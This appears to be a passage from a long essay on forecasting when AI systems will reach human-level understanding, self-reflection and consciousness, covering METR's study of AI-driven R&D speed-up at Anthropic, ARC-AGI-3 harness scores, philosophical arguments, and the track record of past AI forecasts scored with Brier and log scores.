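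METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether this has begun. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On one reading of that figure, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

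Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls they estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the two numbers can be reconciled. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2.0$$

Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the work would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still do the other 45 per cent at the old pace. Recursive self-improvement therefore depends on AI taking over the parts of research it can't yet do, such as choosing what to work on, where it did worst in METR's tests of judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but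 that progress could accelerate further. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his comments.

METR also listed reasons to doubt its own estimate, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this.

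Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, draws the boldest conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change in its rate. The case for a lasting change rests on scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released.

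If the acceleration is real and general, it would bring forward forecasts of every ability that research can produce. Ines, who gave her test of self-reflection a 50 per cent chance of being passed by 2046, may have assumed that research would continue at its old pace. At twice that pace, twenty years of progress would take ten, and her median would move to 2036. The 15 per cent she gives to "never" wouldn't change, since faster research doesn't help with something machines can't do. But the move to 2036 assumes that research on self-reflection speeds up as much as research on programming, and Anthropic's index gives no evidence of that.

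### Unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tries to measure something closer to understanding. A system plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, its paper reported a best score of about 0.5 per cent among leading models. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model that OpenAI launched in September, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test.

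ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories so that the model can keep using them. On this harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that such features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

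The difference has already misled readers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise. Someone comparing companies should use the Standard figure. Someone forecasting what "an AI system" will do by a certain date could reasonably use the 99.9 per cent figure, because people will use these models with their memory features switched on. A resolution criterion that doesn't specify the harness could be judged either met or unmet on the same day.

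ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people, since a machine might solve a game but need many more moves to learn it. That gap closed within about six months, when GPT-6 Astra, using the Provider Adapter, took fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This supports short horizons for at least one part of human-level understanding, the ability to work out something new. ARC Prize adds that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The result also has little bearing on self-reflection, because keeping good notes on a game is different from knowing one's own mind.

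### Something missing

Many researchers doubt that more data and computing power will be enough to produce AGI. A March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

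This doesn't by itself imply a long wait. Respondents may have disagreed about what counts as a current approach, and someone could find a missing idea next year. To predict a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how long the missing idea will take to find. John McCarthy declined to make that estimate in 1972, and most of today's sceptics also avoid it, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions.

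Forecasts depend heavily on how many discoveries are still missing. If a system needs one discovery, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone will make it, the chance that it has been made passes 50 per cent in the fourteenth year. If the system needs three such discoveries, independent of one another, the chance that all three have been made passes 50 per cent only in the thirty-first year. A forecaster who lists three missing discoveries can therefore reach the 2050s without being pessimistic about any of them. The best reply is that the discoveries may not be independent, because a single advance might provide several at once, as training on text gave language models translation, summary and programming together.

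Lasting memory and learning after deployment matter most for ordinary work. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed once its training ends. A new employee learns over months which colleague to ask and which rules nobody follows, while a model has to be told again or look these things up. METR's horizons only partly reflect this difference, because the people it compares with AI are also new to each task. One reply is that memory can be stored outside the model. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes between what a model stores in its internal settings, what is in its current input, and what it can retrieve from elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's better score with the Provider Adapter supports this reply, because OpenAI's memory features accounted for most of the improvement without any change to the model. But that test involved keeping track of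 a game for a few hours, which is much easier than learning a job over a year.

This gap in memory limits situational awareness, because a system that can't retain information from last week has less information about its circumstances than one that can. It also makes it harder for a system to reflect on itself over time, for example by noticing that it has made the same mistake three times this month. Ethical reasoning about a single, fully described case hardly needs lasting memory.

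Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has stressed a model of the world more than any other ingredient. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data how the world changes and how their actions would affect it. In 2022 he and Jacob Browning, a philosopher, wrote that "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". This claim doesn't cover the many current systems that also learn from images and sound, and it can't be used to predict when those or other systems might approximate human intelligence.

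Marcus has long argued that the missing piece is instead explicit symbols and rules that neural networks can reason with. Both men could find support in ARC Prize's account of how GPT-6 Astra played. The model turned each game into a compact notation of objects, rules and plans, and in another test with more tools it wrote its own programs to search for solutions. Marcus could say that it succeeded by using symbols. His opponents could answer that a neural network invented the notation without anyone building the symbols in. LeCun might add that the games' grids of colored squares are far simpler than a kitchen.

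The argument that a machine needs a body is about meaning. *Language writ large* holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words with the things they refer to. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a thinker with no senses could still reason about mathematics or its own existence. He adds that text carries traces of its writers' senses, and that researchers have already connected language models to cameras and robots. If knowing what words mean requires a body, that matters for human-level understanding, but it matters for ethical reasoning only to the extent that someone must have felt pain to weigh it properly. That premise seems too strong, because people routinely advise others on kinds of suffering they have never had.

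### Whether language models understand

Researchers were already arguing about machine understanding before ChatGPT came out. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Fifty-one per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 67 per cent agreed for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36 per cent thought that text-only tests could measure understanding, so some respondents who thought machines could understand language didn't think such tests could measure it.

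The survey is a poor source for a forecast. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked what was possible in principle, with no date. The results come from 327 people, about 5 per cent of those eligible, and opinion varied sharply between groups. In the United States, 61 per cent agreed with the statement about text-only models, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, attribute the even split to 480 people, but that figure counts everyone who completed the survey, including those whose answers Michael and colleagues left out of their results.

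Mitchell and Krakauer describe a dispute over whether language models understand language. Some people point to fluent conversation and high scores on tests of comprehension as evidence that they do. Others say that models have learned the form of language without its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle. High scores can also mislead. A model called BERT came close to human performance at judging which of two statements fitted an argument, but researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. Once they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

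Mitchell and Krakauer raise several questions that lead to different forecasts. Speaking of understanding in such systems may be a category error, in which case the forecast is "never", whatever the systems do. The systems may instead be forming concepts like ours, and a forecaster would then want evidence from inside the models. Or they may do everything that understanding does by using statistical correlations on an enormous scale. A forecaster can test for human-level understanding with new cases without choosing between the last two possibilities, because a system of either kind could pass.

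Mitchell and Krakauer wrote in 2022 that AI systems lacked the abilities that people's mental models give them, such as predicting robustly in new situations and testing hypotheses by acting, although the largest models showed limited signs of them. ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrow version of these abilities. Its games are new to the player, who has to experiment because no wording gives away the answers. GPT-6 Astra's results therefore make it hard to argue that such systems can only repeat what they have read. A critic can still suspect that OpenAI trained the model on many similar games. The test would also be more convincing if its rules were as untidy as those of an office.

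More recent papers reflect this shift but don't end the dispute. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that sceptics often treat thought as all or nothing. They conclude that a system doesn't think because it fails very large logic puzzles, though people also differ widely in such abilities. The paper concludes that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that models understand, which is a weaker claim than saying they do. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, blame the impasse on describing models in human terms, and propose that models build their own form of understanding from text.

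*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* also treats understanding as a matter of degree, but assumes that deep understanding is human-like by definition. A system could then handle every new case as well as a person and still not count as deeply understanding the world, because its way of doing so was unlike a human's.

### Doubts about computation itself

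John Searle's 1980 argument has no time horizon. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers, but Searle doesn't understand Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, since it too only shuffles symbols according to rules. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

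Searle's argument concerns what lies behind a machine's performance. He granted that the machine's answers may be perfect, so no benchmark can refute him, and his argument gives no reason to expect machines to fail a test of understanding, self-reflection or ethical reasoning. He also accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and denied only that running the right program would be enough.

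Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, in the sense of having a body that must keep regulating itself to stay in existence. He doesn't claim to have proved this. If he is right, better language models would not bring conscious machines any nearer, although machines that were more like living things might.

The opposing premise is computational functionalism, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines as the view that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of. Chalmers holds that silicon is as suitable as carbon and that what matters is how the parts are connected. In his best-known argument, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on behaving and talking normally, and it is hard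 to name a point at which experience would fade or vanish. Someone who agrees with Seth can reply that no chip could do everything a living cell does.

Neither side has an experiment that would settle this, so a forecaster can only divide the probability between them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers cites, about 39 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it, and 29 per cent were neutral. The doubters' share belongs in the "never" row of a forecast about subjective experience, but it applies to ethical reasoning only if the forecast is about what Moor called full ethical agents, which he associated with consciousness.

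### From a list of missing features to a probability

Chalmers shows how a forecaster can turn arguments like these into numbers. He considers six things that consciousness might require and that the language models of 2022 seemed to lack. Besides biology and senses, they are self-models (representations of one's own mental states), recurrent processing (feedback loops within the system), a global workspace (a central clearing-house that makes information available to all its parts) and unified agency (stable goals and beliefs, instead of a different character in every conversation). Chalmers suggests that someone with mainstream views could give each at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. If the six are independent, a system that lacks all of them is conscious with a probability of at most

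$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{6} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 per cent. He warns against taking the figure seriously as a measurement. The requirements aren't really independent, which pushes it up. In the extreme case, where either all six are necessary or none is, it would be 67 per cent. Requirements that nobody has thought of push it down. His own conclusion is that confidence in the consciousness of such models should be somewhere under 10 per cent.

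The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast, because engineers can build most of the missing features. Each one they add removes a factor of two-thirds from the calculation. A system that lacked only four of the six would have a probability of about 20 per cent, and one that lacked only two would have 44 per cent. If only biology were missing, the probability would be 67 per cent, and no engineering in silicon could raise it further. The one-third chance that biology is necessary is therefore the forecast's probability of "never" for silicon systems. It happens to be close to the 29 per cent average for "never" in the 2024 survey of AI researchers.

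For the following decade, Chalmers thinks it reasonable to put at least 50 per cent on someone building sophisticated extended language models, with features such as senses, memory and unified goals, and at least 50 per cent on such systems being conscious if they exist. Multiplying these gives at least 25 per cent by about 2033. His second 50 per cent is lower than the 67 per cent above, which in effect leaves a one-in-four chance that some unlisted requirement is missing even if biology isn't necessary. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a median of 25 per cent by 2034, but this is only weak support for his estimate, since some of them may have read Chalmers.

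The method's weakness is that the answer depends on how many requirements are listed. A sceptic can add six more possible requirements, each with a one-in-three chance of being necessary, and bring the probability for a system that lacks all twelve below 1 per cent without any new evidence. An enthusiast can raise the probability by merging self-models and unified agency into one requirement. However, the steps are explicit, so a critic can dispute a particular one. In an afterword of July 2023, Chalmers wrote that progress had been faster than he expected and that his predictions might be somewhat conservative.

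Self-reflection requires self-models, and on some theories so does consciousness. Chalmers judged the self-models of the language models of his time to be poor. Good self-models could arrive long before anyone agrees that a machine has experiences, so Chalmers's 25 per cent, which is for consciousness, shouldn't be quoted as the chance of self-reflection by 2033. On his reasoning that chance must be higher, because he thinks the systems he describes have at least a 50 per cent chance of being built, and they would have robust self-models whether or not they were conscious.

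## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

A researcher can have good reasons for a predicted date and still have a poor record of getting dates right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the field is regular enough to offer reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions despite coming from rival schools of psychology. Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do, because they have seen the early signs in many sick infants. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but they lack reliable clues because a share's price already reflects public information.

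Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive meet neither condition for skilled intuition. The event has never happened, so nobody can have learned its warning signs, and a researcher who said in 2016 that it would take until 2061 will wait decades for feedback. Confidence doesn't make up for this because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, people can't feel whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude rule of thumb.

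An AI researcher may forecast some things better than others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are similarly skilled at some parts of their work but not others. A researcher who predicts whether an experiment will work finds out within weeks, so she may well have learned to make such predictions accurately. Her forecast of next year's benchmark scores probably deserves moderate trust, and her forecast of when machines will be capable of self-reflection much less.

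Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was remarkably good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. An AI executive whose bold forecast attracts billions in investment may likewise help bring about the progress he predicted. If he turned out to be right about the date, that would be weak evidence that he is good at forecasting.

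### Ninety-five old predictions

The best-known study of past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the 50 per cent date if the predictor gave one and the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He would have entered "10 to 50 years" as 30 years.

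Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of human-level AI with 33 predictions by non-experts. In both groups, over a third of the predictions (21 by experts and 13 by non-experts) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. Experts often differed from one another by fifty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had placed human-level AI about as far ahead as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting it, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

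The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years, so a set of failed predictions is bound to have short gaps between when they were made and the dates they named. The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record whether each predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and at least three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

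Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the predictors did for a living.

| Predictors | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who work on AGI expect it soonest. This may be because they know more, or because few people would devote a career to something they didn't expect until the next century. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that such self-selection could make a group's median forecast around two decades earlier.

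Publicity also seems to skew forecasts toward earlier dates, though its effect is smaller. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. When AI Impacts compared these with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. People with a startling date are presumably keener to announce it. The profession as a whole is therefore probably somewhat more cautious than the experts quoted in newspapers.

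Two analyses found evidence against the Maes–Garreau law, a popular explanation for the dates people predict for AI. The law holds that people predict a life-changing technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of it. The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait in the cleaned data (r = −0.017).

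The idea that AI is always about twenty years away has somewhat more support. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that public predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, as if forecasters had learned little in between. But a forecaster who believes AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does would also predict the same wait in 1990 and 2010, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

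Early researchers' reputation for wild optimism is also based on very few people. The collection has six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the median wait of thirty years. Michie's 1972 questionnaire covered about ten times as many people, and their median answer was fifty years. The respondents who said twenty years were clearly wrong by 1993. Those who said fifty were also wrong by most definitions, but not absurdly so, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the year they had predicted.

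### Scoring a probability

Old AI predictions rarely came with probabilities, so it is hard to say how bad they were. Long-range forecasts in other fields have the same problem. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes Muehlhauser's finding, from a review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, that they were often too vague to judge, hard to check even when precise, and rarely given with a stated confidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether to count it as right.

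With a probability, there is a standard way to keep score. The Brier score of a forecast is

$$(f - x)^2$$

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Lower is better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many questions. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging, because the best strategy is to state what they believe.

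The Brier score penalises extreme mistakes only slightly more than large ones. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.98, and one who gave it 0.01 per cent scores 0.9998. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens, gives them 4.6 and 9.2. It suits questions about rare disasters better, because it carries a heavy penalty for treating something possible as practically impossible.

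Luck affects both scores, and it takes a surprisingly long record to average it out. Suppose that the true chance of each event is 50 per cent. Alice says 50 per cent every time and scores 0.25 on every question. Bob says 30 per cent, so he scores 0.49 when an event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't. His average should be 0.29, which is 0.04 worse than Alice's. But on any one question he is either 0.24 worse or 0.16 better, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.20. After n questions, the standard error of the average difference is

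$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The expected gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors when n is 100. With only ten questions, Bob has a 38 per cent chance of doing at least as well as Alice, because he does so whenever four or fewer of the events happen. After 100 questions, Alice will almost certainly be ahead, but her lead will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Smaller differences take far more questions to detect, and it would take 400 to tell Alice from someone who says 40 per cent.

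These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI rarely are. One unexpectedly good model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same week. If the score differences on n questions have an average correlation of r, they are worth only as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent questions. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred questions count as about nine, and no number of them could ever count as more than ten. A forecaster who does well on thirty AI questions in one year may simply have been right about that year.

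### Twenty-five years of world politics

Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible because history is too complex. They cited work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. But most of Tetlock's questions covered only the next one to five years. In 1988 and 1997 he had also asked small groups of forecasters about the next 25 years, and by 2022 he could check their answers.

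*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of about twenty countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered whether the borders of various countries would change. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues compared people who had worked on each subject with well-educated people who hadn't, and with two mechanical rules. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

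| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Always give the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always say nothing will change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

People beat the base-rate rule even though it used the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known beforehand. On nuclear weapons, the specialists gave an average of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while the others gave 52 and 13. Specialists in borders did no better than other people.

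The nuclear specialists seem to have shared a good explanation of what drives the spread of weapons. One of them wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan held tests the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. However, these three countries are the only positive outcomes in the nuclear data, so the specialists' success rests on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm.

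These results are better than Kahneman and Klein expected of long-range forecasting, but they apply only partly to AI. The nuclear specialists could draw on decades of cases in which countries had built bombs, tried to or given up, whereas nobody has a comparable record of machines acquiring self-reflection. The specialists' main advantage was also in distinguishing likelier countries from less likely ones. A forecaster who gave every country a 12 per cent chance would have been perfectly calibrated over 25 years, but would have rated Pakistan and Sweden as equally likely. If AI experts have a similar skill, they may be better at predicting the order in which abilities will appear than the dates.

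The study also found that people who thought a change reasonably likely in the short run usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Someone who gives an event a 20 per cent chance in five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 36 per cent in ten years and 67 per cent in 25. Researchers who give probabilities for AI in ten, twenty and fifty years may make the same error, which could be one reason why fixed-year questions produce later dates. However, there is no strong reason to expect the yearly chance of an AI breakthrough to be constant.

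In 1997, the specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5 per cent chance on average, while the other forecasters gave it 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out. People who doubt sudden leaps in AI are in the same position. They score well in every year without a leap, but a single one could outweigh all those good scores.

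### Benchmarks and milestones

AI Impacts has asked researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do particular tasks, and some of the dates have passed or are close. If researchers are well calibrated, about half of the tasks should become possible before their 50 per cent dates. In the clearest cases so far, machines could do the task earlier than researchers forecast. They could write simple Python programs at least three years before the date that researchers gave in 2022. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected good high-school essays in about 2026, but chatbots could probably write them years earlier.

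But this comparison is biased toward tasks that machines did earlier than forecast. An early success clearly shows that the forecast date was too late, but if no machine has done the task by that date, a defender of the forecast can say that the task was feasible and no laboratory tried. Reviewers are also more likely to mention surprising results. Scoring the survey fairly would require judging every task whose forecast date has passed, including the unsurprising ones.

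The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a stricter test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

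Some groups of forecasters were more accurate about AI than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
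| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If these figures are the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent over many questions. On three unrelated questions, such a forecaster's figures would all be as low as the superforecasters' less than one time in a hundred. But the three scores were closely related, because the same kind of model improved all of them, so it may be fairer to count them as one large surprise. The overall tie between the groups is also weak evidence. By the arithmetic used for Alice and Bob, 38 independent questions would be only just enough to distinguish someone who correctly says 50 per cent from someone who says 18 per cent.

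Forecasters did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast several measures for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers. Most respondents were early in their careers and expected very fast progress, and half thought that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

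| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Three of the five median forecasts were within eight points of the result, or within 0.03 on RE-Bench's scale. Progress was clearly faster than expected on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat slower on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the result. On the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges did, which is close to the 80 per cent expected.

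The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The survey was open before and after OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models. The median forecast made before the announcement was well below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was slightly above it. When Epoch AI combined the two groups, their errors largely cancelled out.

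Accurate one-year forecasts of benchmarks also don't show whose long-range view is right. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. One reason is that two forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. No result on a programming test will settle an argument between someone who thinks a system that scores 90 per cent is nearly ready to do research and someone who thinks the test leaves out everything difficult about research.

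### Revenue, risk and public concern

Forecasts of what AI would do outside the laboratory were less accurate, and the errors went in both directions. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 per cent confident would contain the actual figure, and only 58 per cent of those ranges did.

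Part of this error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, partly based on numbers from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents underestimated revenue even though they expected faster AI progress than nearly anyone else.

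Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The median respondent expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4 per cent. The actual figure was about 0.6 per cent.

Respondents also gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its own official rating of the risk from its models in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for computer security, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. By counting which forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent, one could say that the respondents got two out of three right. Their average Brier score was

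$$\frac{0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49}{3} \approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 per cent each time. With three questions, neither description means much. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its ratings in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast at all. A forecast about an AI system's situational awareness could fail in the same way if it depended on a company continuing to publish a particular measurement.

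### Robots and Brooks's list

Robots have mostly progressed more slowly than people hoped. Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robot companies, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year. In his summer 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reports no convincing demonstration of a robot that can carry a parcel from a van into a house, although a carmaker and a robot company released a film of something similar in 2019. He knows of no robot that reliably does even one of the tasks involved in caring for an old person, such as helping them out of bed. He also says he was far too optimistic in 2018 that funders would pay for the basic research such robots need. This is one roboticist's account of events he picked, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark results. But it suggests that a forecaster who was too cautious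 about language models in 2022 should not simply make every predicted date earlier.

Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a given year. These are some of them.

| Event | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | 2028 |
| An AI system with an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse | 2030 |
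| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or a six-year-old's understanding of people | Not in his lifetime |

Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day simply repeats another. He thought every day did for the AI systems of 2018. He uses "not in my lifetime" to mean not before 2050, when he would have just turned 95.

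A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If care robots first appear in 2090, "no earlier than 2028" will still have been correct, but it will have been little use to anyone planning a nursing home. Such forecasts are also easy to get right without knowing much. Suppose someone makes them for twenty inventions, each with a 10 per cent chance of arriving before its date. On average, eighteen of the forecasts will be correct. Tetlock's rule of always predicting no change would do equally well up to those dates, yet it had the worst results in the table from his study.

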